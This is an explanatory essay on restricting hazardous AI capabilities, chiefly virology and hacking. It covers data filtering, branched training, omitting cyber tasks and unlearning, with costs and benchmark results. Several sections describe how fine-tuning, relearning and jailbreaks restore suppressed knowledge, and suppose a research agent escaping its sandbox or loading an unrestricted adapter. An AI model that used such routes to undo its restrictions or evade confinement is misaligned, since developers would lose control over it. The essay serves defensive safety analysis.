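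Rathi and Radford found a way to label every token using little compute. They used the internal features of an existing 9-billion-parameter model to label a small sample, then trained a classifier on that sample. The classifier sits on top of small language models, one that reads left to right and one that reads right to left, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" depends on what comes after it as well as before. At 224 million parameters, it beat a larger general-purpose model. Rathi and Radford say only that running it takes "a small fraction of pretraining compute". By the usual rule of thumb, reading a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on it, so labelling the whole corpus would take less than a tenth of the compute needed to train their largest model. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the share would be well under a tenth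 of a per cent.

As a side effect, the filtered models scored slightly lower on biology, the subject closest to medicine, but no lower on other sciences or the humanities. Stricter thresholds lowered performance overall, though larger models recovered much of the loss. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

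In their timing experiment, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective. A developer therefore can't count on saving most of a run's compute by applying the same filter only to the last part, at least if it wants the variant to have as little of the filtered knowledge as a model that never saw the text.

The largest model in that study had 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion. Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That is about 400 times as many as the largest *Deep Ignorance* model. Rathi and Radford warn that their trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip past the filter. No published experiment has tested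 filtering on a model close to the size at which a developer would have to rely on it.

### How long the ignorance lasts

The best argument for paying for a second run is that knowledge filtered out of pretraining should be hard to add back later. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by fine-tuning its models on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues use in their relearning test. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. Models that instead received circuit breaking, a post-training treatment that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning. They recovered even when fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

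Rathi and Radford found the same ordering with medicine. To restore a 1.8-billion-parameter model to the level of the unfiltered one, an attacker needed about 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, the attacker needed only about 1.5 times as much as after unlearning.

Results are less encouraging for protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. As with text, filtering worked better on larger models. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences and the effects of mutations, especially for viruses that infect humans, but largely kept their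 skill with other proteins. However, fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families restored the lost performance, and even for the largest models this cost only about $80 in H100 chip time.

The *Deep Ignorance* attack used about as much compute, two chips for 17 hours, but didn't fully succeed. The difference may come from the subject matter. A protein model that has learned how proteins in general fold and mutate may need only a few examples to extend that to a new family, whereas a model has to learn facts about pathogens one by one. If so, filtering should protect best against factual knowledge and worst against skills that build on general ones, which make up most of hacking.

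Filtering may also remove less knowledge than it appears to. Evo 2 is an open model of biological sequences whose developers left data from dangerous pathogens out of its training set. Scale AI, working with Princeton University and other partners, found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of such models and that common techniques can recover it.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when given the relevant abstract along with the question. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering gave the best results across the attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Adding deliberately false biology to the annealing data, which was meant to confuse an attacker further, had no clear benefit.

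These attacks are less of a risk for a developer that keeps its restricted variant in-house than for one that publishes the weights, since an outsider would first have to steal the model. However, the variant itself could carry out such an attack if it is used as an alignment research agent, because it may have chips, permission to fine-tune models and access to scientific papers. If $80 of chip time were enough to restore a capability, the developer would have to control the data the agent uses for fine-tuning as well as what it reads.

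### When the dangerous skill is part of the useful one

Filtering works best when the dangerous text is separate from everything else, as most virology is. Text about hacking overlaps much more with ordinary programming. If a research agent writes a fast C routine to process a model's internal data and the program crashes, the agent has to find the loop that wrote past the end of an array, identify the memory it overwrote, and trace what the program did next. An attacker would start with the same steps, then choose data that overwrites memory in a way that makes the program run the attacker's code. Only this last step is specific to an attack, and it takes up a small part of the text that explains how memory errors work.

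A filter could remove material that is plainly about attacks, such as tutorials on writing exploits. It would have more trouble with bug reports and discussions of why a fix was necessary. Keeping them teaches the variant how vulnerabilities arise, but removing them makes it worse at debugging, which is a large part of its job. Token filtering would help with a page that mixes an ordinary explanation with an attack, but not with an explanation that serves both purposes. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies knowledge related to a subject, not the text that improves the capability, and that this kind of filter is hard to get right for dual-use information.

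Filtering text also doesn't remove the skill a model gains from reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. A model that has learned to guess how unfamiliar code fails and test its guesses may, with a manual and enough attempts, rediscover much of what the filter removed. None of the filtering experiments above tried to remove hacking ability from a model that could already program well, so nobody has measured how much such a model would rediscover.

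Recovering the ability lost to filtering takes more compute. If the variant has a compute ratio of 0.9 on programming, and more training helps it as much as it helped the unrestricted model, it would need about 11% more training to catch up. That would add about $44 million to a $400 million pretraining run, nearly nine times the whole filtering budget in the earlier example. At a ratio of 0.7, catching up would cost about $170 million. An overly strict filter can therefore be far more expensive than a slow one, and the extra cost is easy to overlook because it appears in the training bill.

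Restricting a model for the sake of alignment research can conflict with the research even more directly. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI papers that describe how a model might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, and Rathi and Radford suggest removing material about honeypots, the staged situations that test whether a model will misbehave. Such text makes up a tiny share of a corpus and has few other uses, so removing it would do little harm to the model's other abilities. But a model meant to help design those tests has to know what they are, and the developer would have to supply the missing papers case by case.

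### Filtering or guarding the model

A developer can also leave the knowledge in and use classifiers to screen the model's inputs and outputs, which avoids the second training run. There are serious arguments for this approach in the case of chemical and biological weapons. The knowledge has many legitimate uses, which filtering would prevent. Filtering may also protect less as models get better at research, because a model that can find papers and reason from them depends less on what it learned in training. The results with supplied abstracts support this. Developers can adapt classifiers to a new threat or jailbreak without changing the model, whereas changing what a filtered model knows requires further training, and removing something the filter missed may require another full run.

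Judging whether filtering failed at a particular company depends partly on numbers that developers don't publish. An outsider would need to know how carefully the company built its filter, how much filtering reduced dangerous knowledge compared with an unfiltered model, and how much it reduced related knowledge. Anthropic's 2025 experiment provides some of this information for one medium-sized model. Its result depended heavily on which classifier the researchers used, so a disappointing result with a poor filter is weak evidence against a better one.

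Classifiers also don't help once the weights are public. Agencies that tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, TechInformed reports. Anyone can now download the model and run it without outside screening. An open-weight developer that filters its only model pays for the filtering and accepts any resulting loss of ability. A developer with a closed model and good classifiers would pay for a whole second training run to get a model that still lacks the filtered knowledge if the classifiers fail.

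## Splitting one base model into variants late in training

A developer that wants one model trained on a filtered corpus and another trained on the full corpus needs two full training runs, even though the corpora may differ by only 1%. Branching avoids most of this duplication. The developer pretrains one model, saves a copy of its weights (a checkpoint), and trains copies of the checkpoint further in different ways. Roland and colleagues compare branching with other methods. They train the shared model only on filtered text, then train each branch on one of the subjects that the filter removed.

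### Why the restricted model comes first

If the shared pretraining run uses filtered text from the start, the finished checkpoint is already the restricted base model, and the developer makes the unrestricted one by training a copy on the withheld documents. If the shared run used all the text instead, the developer would have to remove virology knowledge from one copy after training, which is difficult. Starting the filter late in the run doesn't help much either, as the timing experiment by Rathi and Radford showed.

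The extra pretraining work therefore falls on the unrestricted model. This stage can't use withheld text alone, because a network trained only on virology papers for a while gets worse at other things. The usual remedy is to mix general text back in, which is called rehearsal. In their experiments on children's stories, Roland and colleagues used two batches of general text for every batch on the withheld subject.

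Rehearsal can cost more than training on the withheld text itself. Suppose the filter held back 1% of the corpus in the $400 million pretraining run from the earlier example. One pass over that text costs $4 million, which an ordinary run would have spent anyway, and rehearsal adds $8 million. The model may need several passes to learn the subject. Roland and colleagues trained their modular model on the special subjects at three to four times their natural share. With four passes and the same rehearsal ratio, the stage costs $48 million, $44 million more than an ordinary run would have spent on that text.

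A stage of that size also takes time. It is 12% of pretraining, so if the main run took three months, the unrestricted model would start post-training about 11 days after the restricted one. A company whose unrestricted model is its flagship product may mind the delay more than the money.

### What the unrestricted model may lose

A filtered model's resistance to relearning what was removed makes it safer, but also harder to turn into an unrestricted one. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* stayed behind the unfiltered one even after long fine-tuning on the forget set. That resistance helps against attackers, but a developer building the unrestricted branch faces much the same obstacle. The developer does have far more text to train on. The attack used less than 0.06% as much text as the models had trained on, while each special subject in the main experiment by Roland and colleagues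 came to about 0.25% of the general corpus. A developer can use everything its filter removed and keep training until the scores stop rising.

Splitting late may also reduce general ability. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work in which teaching a subject in a separate, later stage damaged what a model had learned in pretraining, while mixing the subject in from the start avoided this. In their own test on children's stories, fully fine-tuned branches learned the late subject as well as an ordinary model did, but reached a compute ratio of only 0.87 on general text, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. Part of that loss arose because the base and all its branches shared one fixed compute budget, so the base trained for fewer steps. With realistic text, the order in which the model saw the data made little difference.

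They expect that the order could matter more if the withheld text were a larger share of the corpus. This is a particular concern for hacking. If a strict filter also removed a lot of ordinary code, the unrestricted model would have to learn much of its low-level programming in a short stage at the end.

### One branch for the public and one for specialists

In one proposal, a company pretrains and mid-trains a single model on filtered data, then splits it into two branches. The general-use branch goes straight to standard post-training. It would know the withheld subjects only up to perhaps the first year of a PhD, which is enough for more than 99% of users. The dual-use branch continues pretraining on the withheld text and any other sensitive data the company holds, then goes through standard post-training separately. Only people who register in advance, such as biologists, can use it.

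The case for splitting a model depends on who needs the restricted knowledge and who might misuse it. If a small group of scientists needs advanced virology and the danger comes from the general public, the split gives each group roughly the access it should have. Splitting suits hacking less well, because programmers are a large share of AI customers and many of them have to find and fix security flaws in their ordinary work. The "specialist" variant might therefore end up serving a large part of the market.

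A company that adopted the proposal could use its general-use branch as the restricted variant for alignment research. It would already have paid to post-train that branch for customers, so the research team would only need to pay for some further testing. The dual-use branch would then count as the extra model. The total cost would be the same whichever branch counted as extra, but the restricted variant would no longer need its own budget.

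### Full copies and adapters

Full fine-tuning copies the whole checkpoint and adjusts every weight in the copy, producing a second complete model that the company has to store and load onto chips separately. In Roland and colleagues' comparison, which covered five capability profiles, full fine-tuning took no more training compute than one ordinary run but left five times as many weights to store, one full set for each profile.

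The alternative is to hold the base model's weights fixed and train a small add-on, known as a low-rank adapter or LoRA. A layer's weights form a large table of numbers, $W$. The adapter adds the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where the developer picks a small value for $r$. The adapter stores $2dr$ numbers, while a full copy of $W$ stores $d^2$. With $d = 8{,}000$ and $r = 100$, that is 1.6 million numbers instead of 64 million, or 2.5%. Switching the adapter off exactly restores the restricted model, so one copy of the base can serve both variants. If the company used both variants in-house, it would have to keep the adapter file away from the restricted agent, which could otherwise load it.

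Adapters save much less on training compute. Every token still has to pass forward through the whole network, and the error signal still has to pass back through it. The developer avoids only computing updates for the fixed weights, about a third of the operations, and still has to do the same rehearsal.

Small adapters also hold less, and Roland and colleagues warn that they may lack the capacity to learn a subject at the scale of pretraining. They add that their own experiments favoured adapters by using little subject-specific text and training on it only once. In their tests, adapters for different subjects generally interfered with each other when several were active at once. A developer with one unrestricted model would probably do better to train a single adapter on all the material it withheld.

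Nobody knows how well the separation survives post-training. Roland and colleagues list this as a limitation and think that instruction tuning or reinforcement learning could either strengthen the separation or weaken it. The answer greatly affects cost, because the two variants would share nearly everything if the developer could post-train the restricted base once and add the adapter afterwards. But the unrestricted model would then have been trained on the virology papers and not on virology tasks, and fresh training on raw documents might undo some of its assistant behaviour. It is safer to assume that each branch needs its own post-training.

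### Leaving out the dangerous tasks

A developer can also split the variants during post-training and restrict one by leaving hacking tasks out of its reinforcement learning while keeping the other tasks. A typical hacking task gives the model a program with a flaw and rewards it for reading a secret file it should not be able to reach.

Omitting hacking tasks from a variant's late training requires no corpus filter and uses slightly less compute because the model does fewer tasks. The main work is sorting the tasks, which is hard when a task, such as diagnosing a memory error, teaches both debugging and exploitation. Omission also restricts the variant less than filtering the corpus would, because the variant keeps what it learned about hacking from pretraining and ordinary coding practice. Omitting virology tasks would do very little to limit a variant's virology capability.

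### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has released several models with some restriction of this kind. One is Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, whose hacking ability Anthropic tried to "differentially reduce" during training. It can be compared with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the hacking scores from Anthropic's system card, the document of test results published with each model. The ordinary software engineering scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

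| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| Security puzzles (Cybench) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Full exploit of the Firefox browser's code engine | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 gained eleven points on software engineering and almost nothing on hacking, as would be expected if the restriction had worked, but three problems weaken this evidence. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored close to the maximum on Cybench, so that test had little room to show a gain. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 made partial progress in 45.2% of attempts, about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, so some hacking skill did improve. There is also no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the intervention to compare it with.

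Anthropic's announcement gives no method, estimate of the effect, or figures for the compute and engineering work involved. "Differentially reduce" could mean leaving tasks out, filtering text, or some form of unlearning, which require very different amounts of both.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic was more specific about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8 in May. The Opus 5 *System Card* (2026) uses slightly softer wording, saying that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on these tasks. That wording allows for ordinary coding tasks that happened to teach security. The scores below come from the card and were measured with Anthropic's safeguards switched off. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview.

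| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test targets in open-source software where it found a flaw (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Full exploit of the Firefox browser's code engine | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits of Chrome's code engine (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage simulated attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

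Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was worse at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic judged the two models comparable at AI research and development. On one coding benchmark, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the peak score of Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic sells with stricter safeguards. A restricted line for alignment research needs roughly this kind of model, one that keeps its research ability but loses some skill at building exploits.

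However, leaving out cyber training only delayed the skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 described that model as somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests without safeguards, though still substantially behind Mythos Preview. On the Firefox test, the rate of full exploits rose from 1.2% for Opus 4.7 to 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 52.4% for Opus 5 in a little over three months. Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability and had avoided cyber training for the other two models. It attributes the rise to general improvements in capability. If so, each new restricted variant made this way will be better at hacking than the last, and a developer would need stronger and more expensive methods to prevent that.

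The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found an even smaller gap. It ran an earlier checkpoint of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, where the model starts with a foothold and must chain attacks together to reach a goal. Opus 5 completed the simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a hardened version that no model had solved, it got one step further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than the Mythos models. The institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it has access.

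These simulations have planted weaknesses and no human defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-run network. But they represent the risk from research agents better than the exploit tests do. An agent that does alignment research is already inside the company's network, and it might need only reused passwords and outdated software to escape its confinement. Leaving out the hacking tasks seems to have had the least effect on that kind of attack.

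The remaining gap in exploit-building has persisted. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as far ahead of Opus 4.8 on exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. It reports that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost every hacking test. It's unclear how much of the gap comes from the omission. Mythos is also a different class of model, and thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead in general capability to its larger size. A larger model would probably be better at hacking even if both had trained on the same tasks.

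Anthropic's account of how it trained Opus 5 covers data sources, general cleaning and filtering, and post-training. It gives no compute figures and doesn't explain how Anthropic decided which tasks counted as cyber. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news summary of the release, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. So an outsider can't tell whether Opus 5 shares a base model with any Mythos model, and therefore whether it counts as a branch.

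Keeping a separate restricted model may have cost Anthropic almost nothing. Opus 5 sells at half the price of Fable 5, and Anthropic would presumably have trained a cheaper model like it whether or not it wanted a restricted one. Leaving the hacking tasks out of that model's training adds no training run. It may also have spared customers some interruptions, since Anthropic expects its classifiers to interrupt Opus 5 about 85% less often than Fable 5. A developer with several sizes of model could use a smaller one as its restricted model, and its main loss would be the extra ability of the largest.

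### Adding hacking ability to a shared base

The opposite approach trains a copy of the general model further on the dangerous subject. This is the dual-use branch again, with hacking in place of biology. Security Boulevard's *The Wall Around Claude 4.7 Does Not Extend to Dread* (2026) reports that OpenAI limits its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to members of a programme named Trusted Access for Cyber.

A company could make a specialized security model in two ways. It could train a copy of the general model on extra security tasks, which adds ability but takes more compute. Or it could train a copy to refuse fewer security requests, which takes little compute but leaves the general model with the same underlying abilities as the security model. The general model is a restricted variant in a useful sense only with the first method. The two products would look much the same to customers, because both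 would do more for them than the general model.

Specialised models also tend to have few users. Security Boulevard reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations. Roland and colleagues point out that a separate deployment with few users is inefficient because its chips are idle much of the time, and an adapter on a shared base would reduce that waste. After the release of Opus 4.7, ITPro speculated that Anthropic's Opus family could split into sub-models specialised for certain tasks. Each one would add the cost of its own post-training and testing.

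### How much compute two variants can share

The illustrative figures from earlier, $400 million for pretraining and $100 million for post-training, show what branching saves. Two separate runs cost $1 billion. If both variants use one pretraining run and each gets its own complete post-training, the total is

$$400 + 100 + 100 = 600 \text{ million dollars}$$

which saves $400 million, or 40%. If $s$ is the share of a model's training cost that goes to post-training, the fraction saved is $(1 - s)/2$, so it shrinks as reinforcement learning takes more of the budget. The marginal cost of the restricted variant falls from $550 million to $150 million, still counting $50 million for filtering, testing and serving.

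With omission, the developer could split the variants even later by running all the ordinary post-training first, saving the checkpoint as the restricted variant, and giving the hacking tasks only to a copy. Suppose those tasks take 5% of post-training compute and rehearsal takes twice as much. Rehearsal then adds 10% to the cost of one post-training run, and the developer repeats no other training. The table gives total training compute for both variants in millions of dollars.

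| How the two variants share training | Post-training is 20% of the training bill | Post-training is 50% | Post-training is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One pretraining run, two full post-training runs | 600 | 750 | 900 |
| One pretraining run, hacking tasks last | 510 | 525 | 540 |

The cost in the bottom row stays low however much the developer spends on reinforcement learning, but this option gives the weakest restriction because both variants were trained on the whole corpus. To withhold the knowledge as well, the developer needs a filtered base and the continued pretraining described above, which adds $8 million to $44 million to the middle row's $600 million. The bottom row also assumes that the split comes at the end. Developers usually finish post-training with work on refusals and manner, and they have to do any of that work that follows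 the split twice, once for each variant.

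## Removing a capability after training

Branching works only if the developer withholds the dangerous text from the shared pretraining run, but unlearning can start from a finished model that already has the capability. The developer copies the unrestricted model and briefly trains the copy to do badly on the forget set while keeping its behaviour on the retain set steady. In the cost formula, $p$ is zero and $q$ is usually tiny, so unlearning is one of the ways to get a restricted variant that needs the least compute. Its major weakness is that a little more training often restores the capability.

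### How unlearning works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct next token more likely. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, makes that token less likely in the forget set, the text the model is meant to forget. Because a token can always become less likely, the training can keep damaging the model long after the model has become useless on the subject. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which the developer mixed in ordinary training on retained text and still broke the model. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model answered correctly and then repeated the word "work" over and over.

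Later methods often give the forget set a fixed target instead. They still add a second term for the retain set, with a weight $\alpha$ that sets how much it counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token as it passes through the layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) builds on RMU, whose loss is

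$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x_{\text{forget}}} \lVert M(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x_{\text{retain}}} \lVert M(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $M(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at one layer of the model being trained, $M_0(t)$ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and $L$ is the number of tokens in the passage. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes the activation for every token of dangerous text towards the same meaningless vector, so the later layers get little useful information. The second term keeps the activations for all other text close to their original values. For Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the usual settings are $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$.

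MaxEnt, which Roland and colleagues used as their example of unlearning, works on the model's output. At each position the model gives a probability $P_t$ to every one of the $K$ tokens in its vocabulary. MaxEnt trains it to spread those probabilities evenly over dangerous text, as an untrained model would:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxEnt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\log K - H(P_t)\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

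$H(P_t)$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the passage. The forget term reaches zero when all tokens are equally likely, and then no longer affects training. The retain term is the ordinary prediction loss.

### What one run costs

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both RMU's forerunner and the weapons-knowledge questions used in the filtering experiments. The method computed the loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to run on a 34-billion-parameter model. The longest runs in the paper's hyperparameter search used 1,000 batches of text.

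Roland and colleagues ran MaxEnt unlearning for 2,000 steps per capability profile. Their 800-million-parameter baseline model trained on about 16 billion tokens in batches of 688,128 tokens, or roughly 23,500 steps. One unlearning run therefore took 8.5% as many steps as pretraining. If its batches were the same size, it processed about 1.4 billion tokens, or twice that if each step also needed a separate batch of retained text.

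The implication for a frontier model depends on whether the number of tokens stays fixed as models grow or rises with pretraining. The table applies both assumptions to the $400 million, 16.5-trillion-token run from the filtering example.

| Assumption | Tokens per unlearning run | Cost of one run | Cost of twenty runs, to tune the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens as in the small experiment | 1.4 billion | about $33,000 | about $670,000 |
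| Same 8.5% share of pretraining | 1.4 trillion | about $34 million | about $680 million |

Under the second assumption, tuning would cost more than pretraining the model again on filtered data. The first assumption is probably much closer to the truth, since 1,000 batches or fewer were enough to tune a model more than forty times the size of the one Roland and colleagues trained. If so, the training cost in the earlier $550 million example falls to almost nothing, leaving the $50 million for data, testing and serving.

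The data also takes less work to prepare, because the developer needs only a sample of the dangerous text and doesn't have to find every instance in the whole corpus. For hacking, *The WMDP Benchmark* collected documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had an open language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored at least 9. Its retain set was text from Wikipedia.

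### What the model loses as well

The same paper treated Yi-34B, an open chat model, for biology and hacking together. Guessing scores 25% on all of these tests.

| Yi-34B's score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Hacking | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| Virology, within MMLU | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College computer science, within MMLU | 67% | 52% |
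| Computer security, within MMLU | 84% | 46% |

The overall loss looks modest, but much of it falls on subjects close to the removed ones. For a research agent, losing fifteen points in computer science is much more serious than losing virology, and a general benchmark average largely hides it. Similar trials on harmless subjects gave mixed results. Removing physics from Zephyr-7B barely changed its mathematics score, while removing law cut its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%.

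A developer can make up for ability lost to filtering the training data by training the model for longer. This is riskier after unlearning, because more training on programming may also restore the model's ability to hack.

### How quickly the capability returns

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether unlearning erases facts or only hides them. Their strict standard for erasure was that if a model has lost the year the World Health Organization was founded, its weights should look no different from those of a model that originally learned another year.

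"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearned knowledge is still in a model's weights. It uses facts that can't be guessed from one another, split into two groups. The model unlearns both groups, is fine-tuned on the first, and is then tested on the second. Because the first group can't teach the second, any recovered accuracy must come from knowledge still in the weights. The paper tests three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. It considers only runs in which unlearning lowered retained accuracy by 5% or less. For every method, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning.

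Even training on unrelated data can undo unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability of a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. The researchers concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as ordinary safety fine-tuning.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why relearning can reverse unlearning. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions that all kinds of text share, and existing methods change the model mainly along those directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but it reversed changes along the many minor directions, where activations vary less, much more slowly. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the main directions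 from the activations before computing the loss. They also tested an existing technique, CIR, that removes main directions from the weight updates.

They applied both to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of a network's feed-forward layers away from their original values. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, tested on hacking questions with a split like Deeb and Roger's.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hacking, after unlearning | Hacking, after relearning |
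|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge. After relearning, the model scored 6.6 points above guessing, compared with 32.6 for the original model, so about a fifth of the measured knowledge came back. Most of the improvement in resistance came from CIR. Adding only MCU to RMU barely helped, and accuracy still recovered to 53.9%. Finding the main directions takes little compute, so the added resistance requires little extra compute. The evidence comes only from a small model answering multiple-choice questions under one kind of relearning.

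Other methods train the model to withstand tampering. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes one that, at each step, finds the small change in the weights that would best restore the knowledge, then trains against it. This roughly doubles the computation per step. The method reportedly matched TAR, which uses much more elaborate training, while running over 600 times faster. If a basic unlearning run cost $33,000, one that took 600 times as much compute would cost about $20 million, and tuning it would multiply that again.

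Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got larger gains by moving the suppression into pretraining. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, they trained models of up to a billion parameters on filtered text. After every fifty ordinary steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on documents the filter had removed. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model's error on medical papers. For the largest model, this took about 100,000 tokens after filtering alone, 150,000 after filtering followed by RMU, and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression during pretraining. The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, with little damage to general ability.

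Treating a finished model this way takes a complete second pretraining run on filtered data, plus 2% more steps. The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of what the largest model trained on. The figure for filtering alone seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models still lagged after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the two papers use different measures. A model can probably learn to predict the style of medical papers well before it can answer medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi also found that their suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one on medical questions at the end of a longer attack.

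### When suppression might be enough

A developer that publishes its weights should expect someone to try to restore the removed capability. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make undoing them more laborious. The developer can't recall copies or reliably monitor what people do with them. Unlearning therefore offers little protection for open-weight models if a short fine-tuning run can reverse it.

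A developer that keeps its weights private controls who can fine-tune them. *The WMDP Benchmark* presents a removal method intended for models with private weights and reports that fine-tuning defeats it. The method held up better against people who could only send prompts. An automated search found a prompt that got a hazardous biology answer from the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but on the treated model the search still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service gives up some of this protection, since attackers have used such services to remove safeguards.

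The case for suppression in an in-house research variant depends on the same control. If only a few engineers can start a training job on the variant, nobody else can train the capability back into it. An agent that tried to break out of its sandbox would have to do so with its hacking ability suppressed, and the company could withdraw the model at any sign of trouble. At a few tens of thousands of dollars of compute, suppression may be worth adding to monitoring and sandboxing.

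Jailbreak prompts can also recover hidden knowledge without fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger note that hand-written jailbreaks got past RMU even though many automated ones had failed. A research agent reads large amounts of text and may write prompts for copies of itself, so it could find a jailbreak that works, by accident or by trying. An agent that can run fine-tuning jobs, or a thief with a copy of the weights, could also train the capability into a filtered variant, but restoring a suppressed capability would take less work.

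The published tests also measure the wrong thing for hacking, since they mostly use multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* itself warns that such questions can miss dangers that appear only in longer, end-to-end tasks. Suppression is therefore reasonable as one layer of protection for a model that the company would monitor anyway, but it is a poor reason to give that model more freedom.

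### Repeating the work on every checkpoint

Unlearning changes one model's weights, so a developer has to repeat it for each new unrestricted model. The code, the forget set and the tests can be reused, but the settings may not carry over. *The WMDP Benchmark* used a retain-term weight of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. Roland and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the retain-term weight separately for each profile, even though every profile started from the same model.

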